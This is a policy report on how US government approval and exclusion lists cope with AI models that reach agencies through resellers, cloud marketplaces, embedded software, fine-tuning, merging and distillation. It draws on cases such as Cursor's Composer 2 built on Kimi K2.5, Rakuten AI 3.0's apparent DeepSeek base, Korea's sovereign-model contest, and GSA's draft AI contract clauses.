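# Procurement lists and AI models sold under many brands

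## How an AI model reaches a government buyer and what a procurement list does

Governments control some of their purchases with lists. An approval list names the vendors, products or services that agencies may buy or use. An exclusion list names companies or products that agencies, and often their contractors, may not buy or use. Officials in the United States now apply both kinds to artificial intelligence, and many of the entries are company names. Naming companies usually works for a lorry or a photocopier, because the maker's name stays on the machine whoever sells it. But an AI model can reach an agency through the company that trained it, a cloud company or a reseller, inside someone else's software, or under a new name after further training. What does a list of company names control when many companies sell the same model?

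Many companies can sell the same model. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026), a benchmark of online AI services, reports that two popular models, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120B, are each commonly served by 20 or more companies. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) looked at 29 companies selling access to models in late 2025 and found that 24 offered at least one from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that several US governments keep off official devices. The 29 are only the companies visible to one comparison service, so the share is weak evidence about the world market, but it does show how widely one developer's work can spread under other firms' names.

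### The model and the companies around it

An AI model that writes text or code is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs it. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, sets the weights by running a huge amount of text through the model and adjusting them a little at a time until the model predicts the text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's help. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights private and sell only the model's answers.

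Most buyers use a model over the internet without having a copy of its weights. Their software sends a request to a computer that holds the weights, and the computer sends back an answer. Engineers call such a service an API (application programming interface). The company that runs the computer is the host, which may or may not be the developer.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, more specialised body of material. This changes the model's weights and produces a derivative of the original, which is called the base model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that retrain OpenAI's models on their own legal data. The base model's developer often supplies the computers for the retraining as well, so it helps make a product that carries another company's brand.

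A reseller sells access to someone else's model or product without changing it, and an integrator builds a model into its own product or into a system for a customer. One company can fill several roles. Google and Amazon both develop and host models, while Deep Infra only hosts other developers' models, according to *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) notes that a buyer with its own machines can be its own host.

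Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart these relationships in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, using more than 13,000 public documents. They started with 36 model providers and ended with about 9,700 organisations. They prefer the word "network" to "chain" because a firm can supply another in one deal and buy from it in the next. Private deals leave no public document, so the real network is more complex than the one they charted.

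### One model by five routes

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, trains a model called Heron and keeps the weights private. A federal pensions agency wants help summarising case files, and it can use Heron for this in five ways.

The agency can buy from Larkfield directly. It signs Larkfield's contract, its software sends the files to Larkfield's API, and Larkfield's computers return the results. A list that names Larkfield controls this purchase completely. But federal buyers of the best-known models usually go through a reseller. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, lists Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on its *Buy SI* page with the instruction "Contact reseller". "SI" stands for super intelligence, the current administration's term for AI.

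Or the agency may already have an account with a cloud company whose marketplace offers Heron beside many other models. The agency then orders from the cloud company, which also hosts the model. Who sees the data depends on terms that the buyer may not have read. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a marketplace of this type, Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers can ordinarily use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 there only if they let Amazon keep their requests and the answers for up to 30 days and have people review them. Anthropic set this condition but does not receive the material. These terms replaced earlier ones within half a year of Fable 5's launch in June 2026. Securosis, a security research firm, reported that customers at launch had to consent to sharing their data with Anthropic itself.

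The cloud company also decides when to retire a model from its marketplace. AWS says that its retirement dates may differ from the developer's and that only its own dates apply on Bedrock. It makes an exception for one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's terms.

The third possibility is that an agency buys through a government reseller, a firm that holds standing government contracts with the terms already settled, so the agency only has to place an order. The model still runs on Larkfield's computers. Anthropic offered Claude to federal agencies this way for $1 until August 2026. According to Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* page, the deal was available exclusively on the contract of Carahsoft, a reseller, so a search of the purchase orders for "Anthropic" as the seller would have missed it.

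On the next route, the agency may not think of itself as buying a model. Its word processor and email come from a software company, and an update adds an assistant that drafts and summarises with Heron. Microsoft 365 Copilot works this way with Claude. Anthropic acts as a "subprocessor", a contractor that handles customer data under Microsoft's terms. Microsoft lets the customer's administrator allow or block Anthropic's models, and offers a similar control for xAI's. Berry (2026) points out in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude* that Microsoft's safeguards apply but the data still leaves Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft scheduled Claude for release in its cloud for US government customers in August 2026, as an option that an administrator must turn on, according to *Anthropic models coming to Microsoft 365 Copilot Government Community Cloud* (2026).

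Last, an integrator can train Heron further on pension law and sell the result as CaseReader. If CaseReader runs on Larkfield's computers, Larkfield can still shut it down. If Larkfield had published Heron's weights, the integrator could do everything on its own machines, and Larkfield could not stop it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that a developer cannot recall open weights after release. In either case, the order need not mention Heron or Larkfield.

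Under typical contracts, control divides roughly as follows. The agency can of course stop using any of these services itself.

| Route | Name on the order | Who can change the model | Who can see the data | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud marketplace | Cloud company | Developer issues versions; cloud company chooses which to offer | Cloud company; developer only if the terms allow | Cloud company; developer, by ending its agreement with the cloud company |
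| Government reseller | Reseller | Developer | Developer; the reseller need see only the account | Developer; reseller, by ending the subscription |
| Office suite | Software company or its reseller | Developer; software company chooses which model answers | Software company, and whoever hosts the model | Software company or developer |
| Retrained, new name | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator and its host | Integrator or its host; developer only if it is the host |

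Knowledge of the risks is similarly scattered. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that developers know their models' weak points but not how customers will use the models, while users know how they use them but may never learn of the weak points. The company named on the order may also not be responsible for the underlying model. Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech Sourcing* (2026) warns that a vendor may accept legal duties for its own tool but decline to promise that the model underneath complies with the law.

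### Two kinds of list and four kinds of entry

The best-known federal approval list is the Multiple Award Schedule. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, describes it as a long-term, government-wide contract for buying from pre-approved vendors. GSA added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the schedule in August 2025.

In 2018 Congress created the Federal Acquisition Security Council to judge whether particular suppliers or products threaten national security. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), the council recommends an exclusion or removal, and then the Department of Homeland Security can issue the order for civilian agencies, the Department of Defense for its own, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. These orders apply to contractors through a standard contract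 clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023).

An entry on either kind of list can name a company. The first order under the 2018 law, for example, excluded the software firm Acronis and its affiliates. Such an entry applies even when the company is a subcontractor's subcontractor, because the contract clause defines a "source" as a supplier "at any tier".

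An entry can instead name a product. In February 2025, Virginia's governor issued an order barring DeepSeek's AI from state devices and state wireless networks. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes this order and other state measures. For approvals, GSA's page offers "ChatGPT Enterprise", which is one packaged service rather than everything OpenAI makes.

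When a procurement list names a component, buyers have to check what a product contains, not just its brand. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, reported that the federal order against DeepSeek extends to other companies' products built with its models, and that these products are hard to track.

The narrowest entry names a single deployed system, meaning specific software on specific computers with specific settings. Federal agencies make decisions this narrow when an official grants an "authority to operate", which is permission for one system to run with government data after a security review.

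The choice determines which of Heron's five routes an entry covers. An entry for the product "Heron Enterprise" would miss the office suite and CaseReader. An entry for Heron as a component would cover all five routes, but only if somebody can tell where Heron is used. Approval of one deployed system would not apply to the other four. An entry for Larkfield the company looks broadest, since the federal clause covers anything a source has "produced or provided", but the clause does not specify whether CaseReader still counts as Larkfield's product after another firm has retrained it.

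### What a list achieves when it works

Lists are easy to check. To comply with the federal clause, a contractor searches for the phrase "FASCSA order" (after the initials of the 2018 law) in SAM.gov, the government's contracting database, and repeats the search at least every three months. The contractor must also write the same prohibition into its subcontracts. None of this requires knowing how a model works, which is an advantage when thousands of purchasing staff have to apply the rule.

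A list also lets many buyers reuse one decision. Without the Schedule's ready-made terms, agencies would ordinarily spend months negotiating their own, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). GSA announced that its newer agreement with OpenAI fixes a discount for all federal agencies for 27 months from October 2026. On its buying page, GSA also advises agencies to build on security approvals that other agencies have already granted. But the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) warns that shared purchasing can lock many governments into the same contract terms, so one poor decision can affect all of them.

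A procurement list also puts pressure on sellers, because a company that wants government business has a reason to meet the list's conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* proposes that buyers use their requirements in this way to push vendors towards AI bills of materials, which are inventories of what an AI system contains. The approach is plausible, but governments have barely tried it. The Federation of American Scientists' analysis of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah found that 77% of the provisions were standard boilerplate and only 5.3% dealt with transparency, so these contracts put little pressure on sellers to be more transparent.

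### Three conditions

All of these benefits depend on the entry naming the right model or company. If officials want Heron out of the pensions agency but list only one reseller, the agency can order Heron from another reseller right away. If they only want to end a bad contract with that reseller, listing Heron harms everyone else who sells it.

The buyer must also be able to find whatever the list names, which can be difficult even within a single cloud. AWS describes four ways for a customer to run DeepSeek's R1 model or smaller models derived from it, and warns that its recommended blocks do not apply to copies that the customer has imported or runs directly on rented machines. The federal clause requires contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into information they already possess, but does not require an audit. A contractor whose supplier never mentioned Heron could make that inquiry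 honestly and find nothing.

A procurement list must also name whatever carries the risk. If the worry is that a foreign government could read the agency's files, the risk depends largely on the host and the laws that bind it. A copy of DeepSeek's weights on an American company's computers need not send anything to China. If the worry is a flaw or bias that training put into the weights, the American copy has it too, and CaseReader may have inherited some of it from Heron. The model can also change after approval. When GSA listed Claude in 2025, it promised agencies "continuous updates", so the model that answers an agency's questions next year may not have existed when GSA approved the vendor.

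## How a model's origin disappears behind another brand

A model can lose its developer's name when a company resells it, builds it into another product, switches between it and other models, trains it further, merges it with another model, or trains a new model on its answers. Some evidence of the origin usually survives, but the seller, host or developer tends to hold it, so buyers have to ask for it or work out the origin themselves.

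### Resale, embedding and routing

A reseller usually keeps the model's name, because customers come looking for Claude or Kimi. The developer's name drops out of the order and the accounts but stays in the product description. If the weights are private, the host is either the developer or a cloud company that has an agreement with the developer, and it has a record of the reseller's account. With an open-weight model, the developer may see nothing. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many hosts. Moonshot would ordinarily have no record of a request to another company's computers. Under K3's licence, however, a company that sells access to the model must sign a separate agreement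 with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Those larger hosts, at least, are named in a contract with Moonshot.

Customers use an embedded model through another company's product. Microsoft tells its customers that Anthropic handles some of their data, so an administrator can find out that Claude is in the office suite. A smaller software company may tell its customers nothing. The evidence is then in its contract with the host and in the requests, each of which includes a short label identifying the model to run. A skilled user can sometimes read this label if the request goes directly from the customer's computer to the host, but if it goes through the software company's servers first, the user sees only traffic to that company.

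Some products use several models, and a program called a router picks one for each request according to difficulty, price or which service is available. The pensions agency's assistant might send nine case files to Heron and the tenth to a cheaper model from another developer. Even if the seller gave the agency an accurate list of every model in the product, the agency would need a log of individual requests to know which one had summarised a particular file. The router's operator holds that log, decides how long to keep it, and can change the choice of models without the customer installing anything.

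### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Further training can hide a model's origin more thoroughly, because the result is a different model and the company that made it can fairly name it. In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that sells an AI code editor, released a model called Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credited the model's gains to "our first continued pretraining run", which had provided "a far stronger base" for reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining means feeding more text to a model that has already learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for completing tasks. Cursor did not say whose model it had started with, and since it had released two Composer models before, a reader could easily have assumed that model was Cursor's own.

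A user named Fynn identified the underlying model within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debug proxy, a program running on the user's own machine, and read the outgoing requests. They specified the model "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Anysphere is the company behind Cursor, "kimi-k2p5" is Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5, "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, and "0317" looks like a date. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and quickly blocked it again, so a customer who wanted to repeat the check later would have needed another method.

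Skila AI, a small news site, reported that Moonshot's head of pretraining tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi K2.5's. A tokenizer cuts text into the pieces a model reads. Companies seldom replace it when they retrain a model, because the weights have adapted to those pieces. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees, rather than Fynn, with the discovery, but nobody disputes the finding.

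Cursor confirmed almost at once that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing used for the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. (VentureBeat and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) both report the figure this way, but The Decoder reports a quarter of the "pretraining", which would be a different quantity.) Aman Sanger, a co-founder, conceded that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to do better with the next model.

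He did not explain why Cursor had left it out, but journalists have made reasonable guesses. VentureBeat suggested two motives. Investors valued Cursor at nearly $30 billion on the premise that it does its own AI research, and a Chinese base model might worry government and corporate customers. The Decoder thinks Cursor did not want to admit that it could not build such a model from scratch.

Cursor has been much more open about why it chose Kimi. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the three open models Cursor considered, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, all of which are Chinese. Kimi came first in a test of coding knowledge, with 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did better at keeping track of edits to a file and at predicting Cursor's own code. Cursor chose Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's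 systems.

In early 2026, American developers offered few open models close to the size of Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat notes that Google's open Gemma 3 models stopped at 27 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. OpenAI's largest open model uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, compared with Kimi's 32 billion. Nvidia had just released a stronger American alternative, Nemotron 3 Super, but a company that wanted to build on a very large open model that spring was choosing mainly among Chinese ones. Other products may well be built on Chinese models too, including some whose origin no user has discovered.

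Moonshot said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Fireworks ran the model on computers in the United States and Europe during the reinforcement learning, according to the technical report. The arrangement did not require Cursor to send its customers' code to Moonshot.

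The launch post did not mention the model's origin, but the licence might have required Cursor to show it to customers. Kimi K2.5's terms allow commercial use, but a company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users, or earns more than $20 million a month, must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in the product's user interface. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may have breached this term. Moonshot's word "authorized" suggests otherwise, since Cursor could have had separate terms through Fireworks. The public wording is also hard to apply. When Moonshot first used it, for Kimi K2 in July 2025, Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked whether it would also cover a model trained on data that somebody had merely cleaned with Kimi.

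### Is Composer 2 a Kimi model?

Cursor's extra training changed the model a good deal. The technical report compares Composer 2 with its base model, Kimi, on three programming tests. It gives two scores for Kimi on tests where Moonshot had published its own score.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's private test) | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
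| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2's largest gain over Kimi K2.5 is on Cursor's own test, and its gain on SWE-bench Multilingual nearly disappears if one uses Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5. Even so, testing Kimi K2.5 would have given a poor idea of how well Composer 2 handles the work Cursor's customers give it. Cursor also adjusted all of the model's parameters, whereas many companies train only a small add-on.

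But the share of computing measures cost, and is a poor guide to what the model inherited. Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained Composer 2 only on code. If so, most of the model's ability in ordinary English and other areas outside programming presumably comes from Moonshot's quarter of the computing. Any flaws or biases that Moonshot's training left in the weights presumably carried over too. Cursor trained the model to write better code, and a higher coding score does not show that those flaws are gone.

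"A Kimi model" is therefore a fair warning about the weights but a poor description of the product. It is also misleading about who can see the data, since Fireworks runs the model. "Built on Kimi K2.5" would be accurate, and Cursor's staff have since used much the same words. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, names the base and thanks the team behind it. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 again for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* in the newsletter The Batch. Cursor is now training new models from scratch, so a buyer who had recorded the base of Composer 2 would have to ask again about later models.

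### Rakuten's model and a family tree that stops early

The Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 two days before Cursor's launch made the news, and presented it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model (Rakuten, 2026). GENIAC, a programme of Japan's economy ministry, had paid part of the training cost. Rakuten's only statement about the model's origin was that the company had drawn on "the best from the open source community" and on its own bilingual data, engineering and research.

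Rakuten also published the weights, so outsiders could inspect the files. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that users found "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file, which tells a computer how to assemble the model. KOCPC's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) called the model a rebranded DeepSeek V3. The configuration file alone does not prove this, because a company can copy another's published design and train its own weights from scratch. But Rakuten's model card, the description that accompanies the files, lists 671 billion parameters with 37 billion in use at a time, exactly the same as DeepSeek V3. Rakuten's press release also doesn't mention training the model from scratch, which would be a strange omission for a model of that size. DeepSeek V3's weights are public too, so anyone with enough storage could settle the question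 by comparing the two sets.

The omission also affects other developers' records. Both models are on Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, where a model's page can show a "model tree" with its base model and that model's own base. The tree depends largely on what each uploader declares. The user aixsatoshi published *RakutenAI-3.0-AWQ*, a compressed copy of Rakuten's model, and correctly gave Rakuten AI 3.0 as the base, but the tree on that page ends at Rakuten. If Rakuten's model is based on DeepSeek's, one missing declaration has removed DeepSeek from the recorded ancestry of every later model in the line, even when later developers declare their own bases correctly. An agency that searched those trees for DeepSeek would not find any of these models.

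### Merging, borrowed parts and the Korean contest

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging the numbers at each position. The models usually need to have the same design, and they often share a base model. Someone can merge models in an afternoon without training the result, and only that person has a certain record of which models were used and how they were combined. Anyone with copies of the original models can look for a resemblance, but if an original model's weights are private, only its developer can make the comparison.

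Small add-ons can disappear in a similar way. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes BTL-3, which is an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. When the adapter is a separate file, a buyer can tell which base model it uses, because it won't run without that model. Once somebody merges the adapter's weights into Qwen's, the buyer receives a single model under a single name.

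A developer can also take one complete part from another company's model and train the rest itself. In January 2026 the South Korean government had to decide whether a model made this way was Korean. To make the country less dependent on foreign AI, its Ministry of Science and ICT was running a contest for national foundation models, large general-purpose models that other companies could build on, and supplying the teams with chips and data. Digital Today, a Korean technology site, reports that the ministry asked in its guidance for a domestic model whose makers had done everything from design to pretraining. A fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify.

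The first accusation was weak. On January 1 the head of a rival startup alleged that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he had found that parts of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small set of numbers that rescale the signals inside a model, were 96.8% similar. But these numbers normally start at one in every model and may change little during training, so unrelated models can have similar values. Upstage responded the next day by disclosing its whole training record at a public session in Seoul. Such a record is probably the best evidence of a model's origin, but only the developer could supply it.

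Naver Cloud, part of Korea's largest internet company, used encoders in its model. These components turn images, video or sound into numbers that the main model can process. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reported that Naver had admitted using Alibaba's vision encoder after an analysis put the similarity at 99.51%. Naver had disclosed in its technical report that it used an existing open model's encoder weights unchanged.

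The ministry eliminated Naver on January 15, although Naver's model had passed the performance tests. According to the briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that a team had to start from freshly initialised weights and train them itself. He accepted that developers commonly use outside encoders, but objected that Naver had kept the encoder's weights frozen and done no training of its own on them. After the evaluation was over, Naver protested that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small.

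This rule leaves unclear how much retraining would have made Alibaba's encoder Korean. Under the guidance, foreign models that a team had fine-tuned did not qualify, yet Ryu objected to the encoder because Naver had not trained it further. He did not say how much training would have been enough, but he promised more specific standards for the next round, with scores that would depend on how much of the training a team had done itself. He also treated complaints about Upstage and SK Telecom, another contestant, as concerning lapses in crediting other people's work, which did not affect whether they passed.

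Some critics thought the ministry was asking the wrong question. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that "what matters is the rights relationship". In his view, a country is independent enough if it can modify and run the model without anyone's permission. Naver's entry could probably have passed that test, since Alibaba cannot recall an open-weight encoder that Naver already has. Seong-yeop Lee, a professor at Korea University, defended the decision on the grounds that the ministry wanted AI for core national infrastructure and could not risk technological dependence. The two professors disagree about what dependence means. Rights to a copy protect Korea if Alibaba withdraws its next model, but not against a flaw in the present one. They also do not give Korean engineers the experience of training an encoder, which Ryu seems to have cared about most.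 He spoke of teams "free-riding on someone else's training experience".

The second round did little to clarify the standard. The ministry eliminated Motif in August and kept Upstage, SK Telecom and LG. The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026) gives the weighting as 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' judgement and 25 for users' judgement, so any score for independence must have been part of one of those. The Korea Times (2026) reported that in September the same ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to build a "sovereign" model for cybersecurity.

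### Distillation

Distillation leaves much less evidence of a model's origin, because no weights pass from one model to the other. A company sends a large number of questions to a strong model, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model can have its own tokenizer and design, and its weights need not resemble the other model's. The best evidence is in the request logs of the company that supplied the answers and in the training data of the company that collected them. A model that gives its name as Claude may have been distilled from Claude, but many of Claude's answers are on the internet, and a developer can include them in its training data by accident.

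On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, AA26-251A, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

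The advisory also describes how resale can hide the buyer from the developer. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies bought access through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that get around American companies' regional restrictions, and through marketplaces that automatically obscure who is sending the requests. When a developer blocked one path, the traffic moved to another. Just Security describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated ones. So even the developer's logs, the best evidence available, may show only what look like many ordinary customers.

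The agencies name specific companies and models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both made similar complaints earlier in the year, but the details are not all reliable. The advisory dates DeepSeek's campaign for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources, both of which came out later. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, or the agencies may have treated several campaigns as one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations as an attack on China's AI development and that none of the six companies replied to requests for comment. It also points out that the agencies claim only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, which is a much weaker claim than saying it gave the orders.

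If the advisory is broadly right, American and Chinese models draw on each other. Composer 2 is an American product built on Chinese weights, and Moonshot allegedly trained the predecessor of those weights partly on an American model's answers. Rakuten AI 3.0 may be a Japanese product built on Chinese weights that were influenced by Claude and GPT. If officials counted the answers a model was trained on as part of its origin, they would have to treat Kimi K3 as partly an Anthropic model, and an order against Anthropic could reach a Chinese competitor that Anthropic has never willingly supplied. If they counted only weights, Kimi K3 would be purely Chinese, which is simpler and probably closer to what most buyers mean by origin.

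The simpler rule also fits the risks better, though not perfectly. Distillation can pass on some of the habits and mistakes that show in a model's answers, but it gives the American developer no control over the new model and no access to its users' data. It need not pass on the original model's safeguards either, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a warning from the White House adviser Michael Kratsios that such campaigns can strip them away. An agency that had approved Claude would therefore learn very little about Kimi K3's safety from knowing that Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers.

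## How approval lists admit AI products

A US federal agency normally needs three approvals before its staff can use an AI product with government data. GSA has to accept the seller, a programme called FedRAMP has to authorise the cloud service, and the agency has to permit its own system to run. Nobody designed these checks to identify the model inside the product. In October 2026 GSA added a contract clause for large language models (LLMs), which read and write text. The clause comes closer to identifying the model but still leaves gaps.

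An integrator made CaseReader, for example, by training Heron further on pension law. Suppose Larkfield has published Heron's weights, so the integrator can run CaseReader on computers it rents from an American cloud company. The integrator sells CaseReader to the pensions agency through a reseller.

### The schedule, FedRAMP and the agency's own permission

To sell through the Multiple Award Schedule, the reseller needs a contract with GSA. GSA reviews the reseller's finances, prices and record on earlier contracts, and asks for evidence that the maker has authorised the reseller to sell the product. The contract names the reseller, and the catalogue entry names CaseReader and its maker, the integrator, but neither has to mention Heron or Larkfield.

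GSA also negotiates directly with makers under a programme called OneGov. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reports a deal with a Maryland firm that gives agencies discounts on its software until September 2028. A direct contract removes the reseller, but the maker can still use another company's model.

Schedule sellers must also follow federal trade rules, which generally exclude products made in China. But for a service, the rules use the country where the company providing it is established. An American firm's online service would therefore count as American even if it ran on Chinese model weights. If the integrator replaced Heron with another model but kept CaseReader's name and price, the reseller would have little reason to ask GSA to amend the catalogue.

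FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, reviews the security of a cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. The provider defines a boundary around everything that handles federal data or could affect the security of that data. An independent assessor then tests what is inside the boundary against a list of controls, such as encryption, access rules and activity logs. FedRAMP's public marketplace lists the provider and the service, in this case the integrator and CaseReader.

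How much the assessor learns about the model depends on whether it runs inside the system's boundary. If CaseReader sent case files across the boundary to Larkfield's API, the integrator would have to identify Larkfield as an outside service and account for its security. But the integrator runs the weights itself, on a server that the assessor has already examined. This protects the data better, but it also makes the assessor less likely to come across Larkfield's name. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the catalogue of controls, includes one on the provenance of components, but left it out of the standard baselines on which FedRAMP builds its own requirements.

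Rules that FedRAMP introduced in 2025 cover what happens when a provider changes models. Adding a model to an AI service that is already authorised is an "adaptive" change, as long as no new service gains access to customers' data. The provider must notify customers within ten business days of finishing. Adding an outside company's AI service is a "transformative" change, which requires at least 30 business days' advance notice. So the integrator could probably switch CaseReader to Kimi K2.5 on its own computers with less notice than it would need to start using an American developer's API. This difference makes sense if the danger is a leak of pensioners' files, but much less sense if the danger is a flaw in the model's weights.

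The last step is the agency's authority to operate. By law the agency should presume that FedRAMP's assessment is adequate, so the official who signs can concentrate on the agency's own use of CaseReader: which files staff will upload, who can log in and where the summaries go. The authority is issued in the name of the agency's system, with CaseReader as one component. The same official decides whether a later change is big enough to need a new review. NIST's 2018 guidance gives examples such as a new operating system or an upgraded application. A new model could reasonably count as an upgraded application, but the official would have to know about the change to require a review.

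The agency may also have to test CaseReader under one of two memoranda on AI that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. M-25-21 requires testing and an impact assessment before agencies use AI for "high-impact" purposes, which can include decisions about benefits. Under M-25-22, which covers purchases, agencies are to favour American AI, keep government data out of commercial training and avoid dependence on one vendor. In December 2025 OMB added guidance on President Trump's order against ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. These memoranda bind agencies but not sellers, so GSA set out to write contract terms that would bind sellers too.

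### The drafts of March and June

GSA published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6. It would have required a contractor to disclose every AI system used in the work within 30 days of winning a contract. The contractor would also have had to give 30 days' notice before changing anything it had disclosed or adding another company that provided, operated or licensed an AI system. The product would have had to record "model routing decisions with accompanying rationale", so an agency whose assistant switched between models could have found out which one had summarised a particular file. When a developer replaced a model, the contractor would have had to make a reasonable effort to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side for 30 days if the version was major or 15 if it was minor.

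The same draft allowed "only American AI Systems". GSA defined these as systems "developed and produced in the United States", although Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the term as undefined. The definition leaves it debatable where Composer 2 was "developed", because Cursor did most of the training in its own programme but started with weights from Beijing. GSA avoided that question by also banning any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. This would have excluded Composer 2, and also an American model that used a few lines of a Canadian researcher's open-source code.

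GSA's second draft, on June 17, replaced the ban with a requirement that contractors "maximize" their use of LLMs that US-incorporated companies developed, managed and operated, free of foreign control. Crowell & Moring notes that the draft permitted incidental foreign parts, such as open-source components and published research, if they introduced no security or control risk. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the draft still barred any foreign government from controlling the LLM or having the power to compel disclosure of the agency's data, and any adversary government from developing, managing or operating it.

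The June draft also divided the companies behind a product into four roles. The LLM developer designs or trains the model, the system operator hosts it, the system integrator adapts it to a particular use, and the service provider delivers the finished product to the government. GSA wrote a separate flow-down clause for each role. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties would apply to companies that might have no part in the main contract. The contractor had 120 days from starting work, unless the contract set another date, to disclose every LLM it used or made available and every company in each role. For CaseReader, the disclosure would have included Heron and Larkfield, assuming that the integrator answered truthfully.

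GSA asked the public, among other questions, whether the draft dealt adequately with foreign control of LLMs, where changes to a model could covertly affect the government's data or decisions "without changing the contracting entity". A list of approved vendors would not show such a change.

### Who should answer for someone else's model?

GSA received more than 75 comments on its revised AI clause by the August deadline. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) found that Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft were especially worried about open-source and third-party models. Most of their complaints were about who should be responsible when one company trains a model and another sells it.

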